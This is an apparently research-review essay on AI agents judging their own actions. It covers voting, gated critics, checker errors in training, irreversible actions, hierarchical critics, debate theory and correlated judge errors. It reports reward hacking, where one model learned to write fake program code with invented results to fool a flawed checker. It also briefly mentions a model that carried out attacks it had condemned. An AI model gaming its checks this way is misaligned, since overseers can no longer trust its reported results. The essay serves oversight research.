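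Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, taking more votes makes that wrong answer more likely to win. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proves the general case.

Reasoning may also make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to agree when the model reasoned. For the smaller model on mathematics problems, the chance of agreement rose from 0.379 to 0.509. The models also got far fewer questions wrong when they reasoned, so voting helped about as much as before relative to the room for improvement,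 but the remaining errors were harder to correct by voting.

### What the gates achieved

The researchers also tried to stop bad advice while a search was running. Their simplest safeguard is a gate that compares the result of the critic's latest pick with the best result so far. If the pick did not do well enough, the software picks at random in the next round. Another version replaces this rule with a small detector trained on past searches to recognise harmful advice.

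Across six data sets, the critic without a gate averaged 0.0054 below random search. With the simple gate, the average was 0.0005 above random search, and with the trained detector it was 0.0002 below. The detector did no better than this even though it could distinguish harmful from harmless steps almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.982. In a separate test on eight data sets, two versions of the gate averaged 0.0003 and 0.0004 below random search. These small differences suggest that the gates remove most of the harm, but neither the gates nor the detector guaranteed results as good as those without a critic on every data set. A gate reacts only after a bad pick, so it can't recover the rounds the critic has already wasted.

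Training the critic on the right answers from other data sets brought it to within 0.003 of random search on every new data set, but didn't produce a clear gain on any of them. The training also required knowledge of the best configurations, which a critic would not have in practice.

A firmer way to limit the harm is to keep some rounds out of the critic's control. If the software makes four of the eight picks at random, the search does at least as well on average as a random search of four rounds. In the example with 10 good configurations, it finds one at least 36% of the time. The search method in *BOHB* (2018) makes a fixed share of its picks at random for this reason, so misleading information can slow it only by a limited factor.

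*LLINBO* (Chang, Azvar and colleagues, 2025) lets a statistical model of the measured results overrule a language model's suggestions. It proves that, under standard assumptions, even deliberately harmful suggestions can't make the total loss grow faster in the long run than it would without them, apart from a small factor in one version. A search of only eight rounds could still end up worse with the suggestions than without them.

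### When errors change the agent itself

When a critic is used to train a model rather than to select its best result, each wrong verdict changes the model slightly, and a systematic error repeatedly changes it in the same direction.

Random errors mostly slow training down. If a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, right answers earn a reward 80% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time. The model still learns to prefer right answers, but the difference in average reward is 0.6 instead of 1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors and concludes that their structure matters more than their rate. In one study, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on mathematics problems when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% were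 reversed.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted systematic errors in the checker used to train models to add and subtract decimals. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write fake program code with made-up results. It ended up with 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% when trained with a correct checker. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word but kept most of its arithmetic ability, and got 64.3% right.

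Wrongly rejecting good answers did less harm, because a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers the rejection. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved.

In another comparison, Egashira and colleagues had a checker accept wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, either on both sides or only on one. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start, but training with it gave worse results, probably because it rewarded the model for always erring in the same direction. Someone choosing between the checkers by their error rates before training would have picked the more harmful one.

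### When the agent cannot go back

The AutoML search can keep its best result because trying a poor configuration leaves the good one intact and measured scores show which is better. An agent often can't undo its actions or score their results. The booking agent has no score for a half-finished reservation, and once it submits the wrong date, it may not be able to return to the previous page. *The Critic Can Hurt* did not test such actions, so their effect can only be inferred from the theory.

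The recorded search on ADULT kept its best result, so the critic's seven poorer picks did not lower the 0.930 from the first round. If each pick had replaced the one before, the search would have ended at 0.651.

Random errors can do lasting harm when actions are irreversible. Suppose a critic's random errors cause an irreversible mistake in 5% of steps that the agent alone would not have made. Over a 14-step booking, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. In an eight-round search, wasting 5% of the rounds would lose less than half a round. Picking at random from the agent's own samples is still the same as having no critic, unless the software first removes duplicates, which makes rare and possibly reckless actions as likely to be picked as common ones.

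Systematic errors also do more harm when every step counts. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) distinguishes between judging a learner by its final choice and judging it by everything it does along the way. *HapBO* (2026) proves that fixed trust in bad advice can worsen results by the second standard. For example, suppose one option is worth 1 and another 0.8, and the advice permanently multiplies the apparent value of the better one by 0.7. A search that follows the advice picks the worse option in nearly every round and loses 0.2 each time, however long it runs. If only the best result counted, trying the better option once would be enough.

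How often agents face irreversible actions depends on their tools. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classified 536 tools that software agents can call. Of the 203 that do more than read information, they put 115 in the least reversible class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These labels are drafts. When Waghmare or Sufi rechecked a sample with help from AI, about half of the new ratings matched the draft, and most of the others put the tool in a less reversible class.

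An agent can explore several paths and keep the best result only while it can return to earlier states. The web agent that averaged 20 judgements went back by resetting the site and repeating its earlier actions, which would not work after placing an order. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that tries reversible actions first and puts off those that change stored data. Once it changes stored data, it no longer returns to any earlier page. This suggests that a critic's mistakes should do limited harm before an irreversible action and much more when the agent takes one, so its verdicts most need checking in the steps just before such an action.

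Theory gives some support for this. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most guarantees for learning systems assume every mistake is recoverable. They study a learner that can make permanent mistakes and can ask a mentor what to do. In the worst case, a learner that rarely asks is almost certain to make a permanent mistake, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. With further assumptions about how regular the mentor's behaviour is, the learner can ask less and less often and still do nearly as well as the mentor. This guarantee does not cover a self-critic, because it has no mentor to ask.

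## Hierarchical critics as a remedy

Gao and colleagues suggested that hierarchical critics might compensate for the lack of a guarantee that a model's self-judgement improves its results. The term covers two designs. In one, no more expert judge is available, so the software prompts the model again to judge its own critic's verdicts, which should make each verdict more reliable. In the other, one critic judges the agent's plan or subgoals and another judges its individual steps, which should reduce the number of verdicts that have to be right.

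### Is judging a critique easier than judging an action?

The argument for adding a critic of the critic is the same as for adding the first critic, that checking something is easier than producing it. Suppose the booking agent's critic rejects "Find a table" because the page shows 23 May and the user asked for 22 May. A second critic only has to compare two dates, while the first had to search the whole page for anything wrong. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, make the same point about software bugs, which are easier to confirm once reported than to find. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, propose that this advantage holds at every level, so that critiquing a critique of a critique is easier still.

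The argument works best for rejections. When the first critic approves a click, it reports no fault for the second critic to confirm, so the second critic can check the approval only by repeating the first critic's search of the page.

Reported faults can be hard to check too. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to find bugs in programs and paid experienced programmers to rate its critiques. The raters agreed with each other more when they could compare the critique with a description of a known bug. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones.

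A critique can also be correct but unimportant. In one example from Saunders and colleagues, a critique pointed out that a model's description of a woman's family left out her children's names. The model rated this critique 0.94 out of 1 for helpfulness, and a human rater also marked it as helpful, though the omission hardly makes the description misleading. A second critic that checks only whether the critique is valid would uphold it.

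Saunders and colleagues also gave their largest model pairs of summaries, one honest and one that a person had written to mislead, and tested how well it could pick out the honest one. The model did better when it judged each summary directly than when it judged how helpful a critique of the summary was, even if it could pick the best of many critiques. The model was an early one, and the helpfulness score may have favoured nit-picking. But there is a more general reason to expect this result. A model may recognise a flaw that it can't put into words, and a second critic that relies on the written critique has no access to that knowledge.

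### Experiments with critiques of critiques

Wen and colleagues tested their idea on people first. They recruited 32 graduates and used five kinds of multiple-choice exam question, with 64 of each. At the first level, a participant answered a question and explained the answer. At the second, a participant read two such answers, criticised them and gave a final answer. At the third, a participant read two critiques and the answers being criticised, then gave a final answer.

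Higher levels of critique take more work, so Wen and colleagues compared them with majority votes that took about the same effort. A critique of critiques also requires two answers and two critiques, for five pieces of work in all. The same effort allows a vote among five separate answers, or among three critiques of the same two answers.

| Questions | One answer (%) | One critique (%) | Critique of critiques (%) | Vote of five answers (%) | Vote of three critiques (%) |
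|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at every level, but most of the advantage disappears in comparison with a vote. The critique of critiques was 4.0 points more accurate than a vote of three critiques in mathematics, equally accurate in Chinese reading, and 1.6 points more accurate on average. The average difference is one question in 64, which could easily be chance.

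Wen and colleagues added a further level for both subjects, and accuracy reached 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics. This was again about two questions better than the best vote of equal effort. Participants took no longer at the higher levels. In English, the average time fell from 18.4 minutes for an answer to 14.2 minutes at the top level. This fits the idea that higher levels are easier, though participants at those levels could also see several worked solutions.

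In mathematics, the participants were right 90.6% of the time, while a vote among the two answers and two critiques they had read would have been right only 81.3% of the time, so they weren't simply following the majority. But Wen and colleagues assigned people to the levels at random, so a participant was usually judging someone else's work and may have known something that the other person didn't. A model that judges itself lacks this advantage.

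In the next experiment, a model answered harder questions, criticised its own answers, and then criticised its critiques. A person made the final judgement at one of these levels. The models were two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 and 72 billion parameters. These are the accuracy figures:

| Questions and model | Model alone (%) | Person alone (%) | Person judging answers (%) | Person judging critiques (%) | Person judging critiques of critiques (%) |
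|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 46.1 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 63.3 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 52.3 | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 65.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

People who could answer only a third of the English questions on their own did much better when they judged a model's work. Most of that gain came from seeing the model's answers. The last level lowered accuracy by one to three questions in three of the four rows and raised it by five questions in the fourth. These differences are too small to show a trend. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the critiques themselves, because there is no comparison with votes that took equal effort.

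The third set of experiments used models at every level. In the test closest to a self-critic, one model wrote the answers, the critiques and the critiques of critiques. The models were Gemma2 9B, from Google, and Qwen2.5 14B. Wen and colleagues report that critiques at all levels struggled to beat the plain answers in most cases. The reason becomes clearer when the results are sorted by what the critic had read:

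| The two critiques it read | Gemma2, second level (%) | Gemma2, third level (%) | Qwen2.5, second level (%) | Qwen2.5, third level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 89.8 | 92.8 | 97.1 | 98.9 |
| One right, one wrong | 46.5 | 51.1 | 55.7 | 52.3 |
| Both wrong | 4.8 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The next level nearly always accepted the critiques when they agreed, even if they were wrong, and chose no better than about chance when they disagreed. A second level like this therefore adds almost nothing. Both models date from 2024, and stronger ones may be better at settling disagreements, but they would still have to overrule unanimous critiques to correct a mistake that the first level missed.

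In a separate experiment, Wen and colleagues used critics' verdicts to train a scoring model that then selected answers to mathematics problems. A critic with 7 billion parameters generally gave better guidance about larger models when it was given those models' self-critiques, but a critic stronger than the model it judged did better without them. So extra levels seem to help when the lower levels have more knowledge than the top one, whereas in a self-critic hierarchy every level has the same knowledge.

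### A theorem about perfect critics

Some of the hope for deeper hierarchies comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. *AI safety via debate* (2018) replaces the human judge with an algorithm H whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. On its own, H can solve only problems in the class P. If someone else proposes a solution and H checks it, the two can solve problems in the class NP, such as finding a Hamiltonian cycle.

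Adding a critic extends the reach further. An answer a to question q now counts as right if no objection c succeeds against it:

there is an a such that, for every c, H(q, a, c) = 1.

Here H gives 1 if the answer survives the objection. A reply to the objection adds another "there is", an objection to that reply adds another "for every", and so on. Saunders and colleagues match n levels of critics to the nth level of the polynomial hierarchy in complexity theory. *AI safety via debate* proves that, if the number of rounds can grow with the size of the problem, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

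In chess, for example, one player may claim that a move wins when the judge is too weak a player to tell. The critic answers with the best reply, the first player makes the best response to that, and they continue until checkmate, which the judge can recognize just by knowing the rules. But if the critic overlooks the only reply that refutes the move, the judge will accept a losing move as a winning one. The theorem therefore assumes that both sides play perfectly.

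*An Actor-Critic Approach to Boosting Text-to-SQL Large Language Model* (Zheng, Jing and colleagues, 2024) states two conditions for the corresponding claim about models with n levels of critics. The human at the top has to give correct feedback, and training has to succeed so well that no level produces anything the level above could fault. Otherwise, as the paper points out, the solution may be wrong. A newer theorem in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) greatly reduces how much the judge has to examine, but the result it builds on still assumes debaters of unlimited ability.

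A hierarchy of self-critics doesn't meet these conditions. The same fallible model fills every level, including the top. The levels also don't compete, whereas a debater wins by exposing the other side's mistakes.

### Judging the judge during training

Developers have also used critics of critics to train models. Meta-Rewarding, a 2024 method, had one model answer requests, judge its answers and then judge those judgements. The method used the results to improve both the model's answers and its judgements.

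Later systems for mathematics gave the second judge a narrower task. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a model learned to check proofs by predicting the scores that experts had given them. When assessing a flawed proof, it could earn the full reward by giving the right score, even if it invented the flaws it reported. The developers therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws existed and whether they justified the score, and used its verdicts in training the first.

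In *CAPE* (2025), a second model scores each fault that a checker reports, and the software drops the faults with low scores. This cut the rate of invented faults from 19% to 4%, but the lower rate doesn't show how many real faults the filter dropped. Such a filter also can't add faults that the checker missed. The second judge in *ScalePRM* (2025) is also asked whether the first check overlooked any errors, with the suggestion that it approach the problem from another angle. To do that, it has to examine the solution itself, so it loses the advantage of having only a critique to judge.

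### Fewer decisions at a higher level

The other kind of hierarchy divides the task into subgoals instead of layering one judgement on another. A restaurant booking, for example, has three subgoals: find the restaurant, enter the details and submit the form. One critic could judge whether the agent is pursuing the right subgoal, and another whether each click helps achieve it.

*STAR-PólyaMath* (2026), a system that solves mathematics problems with several cooperating agents, evaluates these questions separately. Its checker tests whether a step achieves its stated goal and whether the reasoning is sound. It challenges a step that misses the goal even if every line is correct, so it catches the steps described earlier that are correct but bring the model no closer to the answer.

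Training methods had already divided credit in a similar way. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, traces the approach to ArCHer, a 2024 method in which one critic estimates the value of each complete turn and a lower level learns which words to write within the turn. *HiPER* (2026) estimates one advantage for the choice of subgoal and another for the actions that carry it out. These methods learn their values from task rewards, not from the model's judgement of its own actions.

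Judging subgoals is appealing because there are fewer of them than actions. Under the worst-case limit derived earlier, a critic that makes 15 decisions with an error of up to 0.02 can lower the success rate by as much as 0.6. A critic that makes three subgoal decisions with an error of up to 0.05 can lower it by at most 0.3, even though each of its judgements is less accurate. The two limits would be equal if the subgoal critic's error could reach 0.1.

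This smaller limit applies only if the agent chooses the steps within each subgoal as it did before. If a step critic is also used, its possible losses are added to those of the subgoal critic, and the limit rises to 0.9. In the worst case, judging only subgoals therefore loses less than judging only steps, and judging both loses the most. It is also unclear whether a model can judge a subgoal to within 0.05, because the value of a subgoal depends on how well the agent will carry it out.

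### Two levels in practice

In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to guide larger models that repair software. Every five or ten steps, the critic read the recent work, named any serious errors and advised on direction, but it was instructed not to give specific commands or code. In one case, an agent's editing command inserted a duplicate piece of code each time it ran. The critic pointed out the repetition and told the agent to rewrite the section another way, which worked.

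The critic was based on Qwen3-4B. It first learned to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger Anthropic model, and then learned to prefer its own clearer and more accurate critiques over its worse ones, with the stronger model as judge. The table shows the share of 500 real software issues that each agent resolved:

| Agent | No critic (%) | Untrained critic (%) | Trained critic (%) |
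|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 |

All six agents improved with the trained critic, by 5.6 to 14.4 points, though Gandhi and colleagues reported the better of the two intervals for each agent, which makes the gains look slightly larger. Some of the improvement had little to do with planning, because the system also reminded the agent late in an attempt to submit its work before it ran out of steps. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted 36.0% of its attempts without a critic and 79.2% with the trained one. But GPT-OSS-120B and o3-mini already submitted more than 95% of theirs without a critic, and they still gained 14.4 and 9.2 points.

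The untrained critic raised GLM-4.7-Flash's result by 8.2 points and GPT-OSS-20B's by 3.8, but it added at most 1.4 points for three other agents and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's result by 3.6. Having a critic judge plans instead of steps therefore does not ensure an improvement. The critic also has to learn how to judge plans, and here it learned from a stronger model.

It is unclear whether plans are easier to judge well than steps. Gandhi and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter critic on critiques that included specific commands and code. Qwen3-32B resolved 13.8% of the issues with high-level advice and 12.6% with detailed advice. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the figures were 25.2% and 24.6%. These differences amount to six and three issues out of 500, so either could be due to chance.

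When Claude Opus 4.6 was itself the critic, Qwen3-32B resolved 40.6% of the issues with detailed advice and 26.8% with high-level advice. In a sample of 50 issues with a critique every five steps, the agent copied more than 30% of its submitted lines from the detailed critiques in 23 cases, and from the high-level critiques in one. The strong critic was therefore partly solving the task itself. Small critics can't write the repair, so high-level advice suits them. That is a reason to restrict what the critic does, but it doesn't show that plans are easier to judge.

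Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira (2026), in *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents*, divide the levels differently. Their agent carries out simple science experiments in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation. The software checks every proposed action against the simulation's list of currently valid actions, repairs small mismatches and blocks other invalid actions. It calls a language model as critic only when fixed rules detect signs that the agent is stuck, such as repeating an action that has no effect. The critic's suggested actions must pass the same validity check.

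With these additions, the average score rose from 51.67 to 64.33 out of 100, and the share of completed tasks rose from 24.0% to 41.3%. The check blocked about 20 actions per attempt, while the software called the critic only 1.35 times. When the limit on calls to the critic rose from three to six, the average score fell to 52.95, close to the original 51.67.

The simplest explanation is that the validity check produced most of the improvement and that frequent criticism reversed it. The check isn't a self-critic, because it relies on the simulation's list of valid actions. The part that does resemble a self-critic helped only when used sparingly. A booking agent could similarly check whether a button exists, but it couldn't use such a check to decide whether clicking the button is wise.

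### What a second veto is worth

A second critic helps less if it tends to miss the same bad actions as the first. Suppose each of two critics passes 20% of bad actions and rejects 10% of good ones, and either can veto an action. If their errors are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bad actions get through. But if the second critic misses 80% of the bad actions that the first missed, 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% get through. Adding a second critic can also block more good actions. With independent errors, the two critics together reject 19% of good actions, compared with 10% for one critic.

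The second critic could instead review only the first one's rejections and restore the actions it considers good. The share of good actions lost then falls to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But the second critic also restores 20% of the bad actions the first rejected, which raises the share of bad actions passed to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%.

Zheng and colleagues give a formula that combines the two kinds of error. Their system turns questions into database queries, and the same model writes each query and helps to check it. If the software keeps drawing new proposals until one passes, the share of accepted proposals that are good is

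p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)q],

where p is the share of proposals that are good, s the chance of rejecting a good one, and q the chance of passing a bad one. The last column applies this formula to an agent with p = 0.6:

| Arrangement | Bad actions passed (%) | Good actions rejected (%) | Good among accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 20 | 10 | 87.1 |
| Either critic can veto, independent errors | 4 | 19 | 96.8 |
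| Either can veto, second repeats 80% of the first's misses | 16 | 19 | 88.4 |
| Second reviews rejections only, independent errors | 36 | 1 | 80.5 |

A second critic's veto removes about three-quarters of the remaining bad actions if the two critics' errors are independent, but improves the result by little more than one point if they make the same errors. If the second critic reviews only the first critic's rejections, the result is worse than with a single critic.

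The second critic's job should be easiest in that last arrangement, because every rejection comes with a fault to check. Even a perfect reviewer of rejections would raise the share of good actions only to 88.2%, because it would never see the bad actions that the first critic approved. Such a reviewer is more useful where false alarms are harmful, as they were for the agents that went off course after being interrupted.

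Adding more levels doesn't fix errors that the critics share. Suppose all critics miss the same 15.8% of bad actions, and each independently misses 5% of the rest. One critic then passes 20% of bad actions and two together pass 16%, as in the example. More critics can't bring this below 15.8%. Meanwhile, ten critics that each independently reject 10% of good actions would together reject 65% of them.

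### How far models share their errors

The value of a second critic therefore depends on how often it repeats the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of models' errors, covers more than 350 models. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. In one collection of questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. In another, with more options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

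These percentages can't replace the 80% in the example, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. The 80% is the chance that the second critic is wrong given that the first is. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark another's. The judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

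More recent evidence comes closer to a hierarchy of critics. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two kinds of judge on texts that people had already rated, such as essays and chatbot replies. The first is an ordinary language model that explains its verdict, and the second is a decision model, which gives only a probability for each permitted rating. One might expect such different designs to make different mistakes.

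Three language models mostly repeated the errors of two decision models in a study by Rao and Callison-Burch. The researchers took the 84 errors about which one decision model, Jev, had been most confident and checked how the language models had rated the same items. The language models gave the same wrong rating in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the figure would have been about 50%. For the second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated nearly as many of Jev's errors (94.8%) and somewhat fewer of the Decider's (79.8%).

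These errors matter most in a cascade, where a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger judge. The first judge's confident mistakes never reach the second, which would usually have repeated them anyway. With the cheaper language models at the second level, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the correct answers to choose the confidence threshold. The cascades mainly saved money. Combining the judges' verdicts by vote didn't clearly beat the most accurate judge either.

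Some of the shared errors may not be real errors, because the official rating was often open to dispute. Among items that several people had rated, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident mistakes. The judges were also rating finished texts, not predicting what an action would do. Finally, the shared errors were drawn from Jev's most confident mistakes. Across all of Jev's errors, the language models still repeated the wrong rating more often than they would if their errors were independent, but on most sets of texts the excess was 19 to 34 percentage points.

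Even so, these were different models, some from different companies. Two levels of a self-critic are the same model, so they probably have more in common. In an extreme case, they could share an aim that leads every level to approve a booking for the wrong date. A new prompt can bring some independence, as it did when Mythos 5 condemned attacks that it went on to carry out. For example, the second level might see only the request and the page, without the agent's reasons or the first level's verdict. That would prevent one level from copying another, but it wouldn't add knowledge the model lacks, and the second level would again be judging the action instead of a critique.

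### Who judges the top level?

The top critic in any hierarchy makes judgements that no other critic checks. Trusting those judgements requires the same four premises as trusting the first self-critic, so adding another level only moves the problem to that level.

In principle, this regress would do no harm if reliability rose with each level. If each level independently caught most of what the previous one missed, three or four levels would leave very few mistakes, and nobody would need an infinite series. Courts of appeal also stop somewhere, and people accept their rulings because the higher courts tend to be more careful. Wen and colleagues hope to show that reliability does rise in this way, but in their tests of models that judged themselves, the second and third levels almost never corrected a mistake on which the level below had agreed.

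Developers would also have to know that the top level is reliable. Agreement among the levels can't establish this, because shared errors produce agreement too. The systems that came closest to settling the matter end the series of verdicts with something other than another verdict from the same model. In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, people make the final judgement. Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira let their agent take only the actions on the simulation's list of valid ones. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a set of tests for models that write and check advanced proofs, uses a model to judge the checkers, but instructs it to follow experts' annotations strictly. That model compares a critique with a known answer, which is far easier than deciding unaided whether the critique is right. A hierarchy of only self-critics has no known answer at any level.

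## Conditions under which improvement can be guaranteed

Some ways of combining an agent with a critic guarantee improvement, but each guarantee depends on an assumption. When a model acts as its own critic, the guarantee applies only if the model's internal knowledge is enough to meet that assumption.

### Following the critic only some of the time

In the example of the search box and the map, the success rate fell from 0.5 to 0.3 because the agent always followed the critic to the map, where the critic's advice was bad. An agent that followed the same critic only occasionally would still mostly use the search box, where the advice was good.

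Kakade and Langford built a method on this idea, called conservative policy iteration. At each step, the software follows the critic's policy π′ with probability α and the agent's old policy π otherwise:

π_new(a|s) = (1 − α) · π(a|s) + α · π′(a|s).

Let Ā be the average advantage of the critic's choices in the situations that the old agent reaches. Let M be the largest amount, up or down, by which the critic's choices differ from the old agent's average in any one situation. If a reward t steps away counts γᵗ as much as an immediate one, and J is the discounted average reward, then

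J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ α/(1 − γ) · [Ā − 2αγM / (1 − γ(1 − α))].

The second term in the brackets is a penalty for the change in the situations the agent reaches. It shrinks to zero as α does, so if Ā is positive, a small enough α guarantees an improvement.

For a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the same proof gives a separate term for each step. In the example, both routes have an advantage of zero at the first step. At the second step, Ā is 0.07, and M is 0.2 because the critic lowers success by 0.2 at the map. The change in the success rate is therefore at least 0.07α − 0.4α².

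The exact change is also easy to work out. The agent now uses the map with probability 0.1 + 0.9α. The critic changes its chance of success by −0.2α there and by +0.1α at the search box. The success rate is then

0.5 + 0.07α − 0.27α².

| Chance of following the critic (α) | Lowest change the bound allows (points) | Actual change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| 0.13 | +0.23 | +0.45 |
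| 0.26 | −0.88 | about 0 |
| 0.50 | −6.50 | −3.25 |
| 1.00 | −33.00 | −20.00 |

The critic helps if α, the fraction of the time the agent follows it, is below about 0.26, and it helps most when α is near 0.13. The bound is more conservative and guarantees a gain only when α is below 0.175. Even at the best α, the mixture raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.45%, so keeping α low enough to be safe gives up most of the benefit that a good critic could bring.

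### The number a self-critic cannot supply

The software can set α without any information about the task, but the guarantee also requires Ā to be positive. Kakade and Langford measure Ā by interrupting the old agent at a random point, taking a random action, letting the old agent finish and recording the result. A success raises the measured value of Ā if the critic would have taken that action more often than the old agent, and lowers it if less often.

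This requires many attempts and an environment that can be restarted from chosen situations. Kakade and Langford note that assuming such restarts is much stronger than assuming only irreversible experience, which is what an agent has on a live booking site. With three possible actions on each page, their formula gives about 13,600 attempts to estimate Ā to within 0.07 with 95% confidence. That figure is for the worst case, but a later test suggests that the method also needs many attempts in practice. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) tested it on a simple four-by-four grid, where making a single change required more attempts than the whole experiment covered.

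The self-critic's own scores are a poor basis for estimating Ā because they are too high on average for the actions it picks, the effect that Smith and Winkler described. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) describes a similar problem across reinforcement learning, where errors in estimated values often lead to a poor choice of new policy. *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) points out that conservative policy iteration can fail to improve an agent if these errors are very large. The remedy in that paper is to run the agent onward from the situations it visits, which again means measuring real outcomes.

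Without a measured Ā, a small α can still limit the damage. If the software has a 1% chance (α) of following the critic at each step of a 14-step booking, about 87% of attempts never use the critic's advice, so the agent keeps at least that share of its old success rate, however bad the critic is. With α at 10%, the guaranteed share falls to about 23%. Internal knowledge is enough to limit losses in this way, but not to guarantee improvement.

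### A verifier that accepts only correct answers

A verifier is sound if every answer it accepts is correct. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compares sound verifiers with a model's critique of its own answers, using problems that an ordinary program can check. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it assigns colours to points so that no two linked points share a colour. In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with misleading names for the actions.

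GPT-4 proposed a solution to each of 100 problems of each kind. Either GPT-4, in a separate prompt, or a program then checked the solution. If the solution was rejected, the model tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In another version, the model received the original prompt 15 times with no feedback, and the program picked out any correct answer.

| Problem | Single answer (%) | Self-critic (%) | Program says right or wrong (%) | Program checks 15 separate answers (%) |
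|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

The self-critic helped only in Blocksworld. In a separate test of its verdicts on graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions. It judged 72.4% of all the solutions in that test correctly, but would have judged 76.4% correctly if it had rejected every one.

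Checking answers with a verifier can't make the results worse than a single answer if the verifier is sound and accepts every correct answer. If the first answer is correct, the verifier accepts it and the process stops. Soundness alone doesn't guarantee this, because a sound verifier that rejects some correct answers could leave the agent with no answer when it runs out of tries.

Stechly and colleagues attribute most of the gain to making many guesses and checking them reliably, and little of it to the content of the feedback. The table supports this, but Blocksworld is a partial exception, since success there rose from 60% to 87% when the program also reported the first error in each plan.

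A sound verifier does not ensure that the model finds a correct answer. If GPT-4 had a 16% chance of colouring any graph correctly on each try, it would solve 93% of the graphs within 15 tries. It solved 40%, so there must have been many graphs it almost never coloured correctly. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. The verifiers ensure that any plan the system returns is correct, but the chance of getting a plan depends on the model's proposals. With a plan-checking program and up to 15 rounds of feedback, the success rate reached 82% in Blocksworld but only about 10% in the mystery version.

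That paper's title is now dated, since Stav and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models can correct many of their own errors on logic puzzles. But better judgement still doesn't guarantee better results. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), which tested OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, calls the model "still fallible and without guarantees" and also recommends pairing it with an outside verifier.

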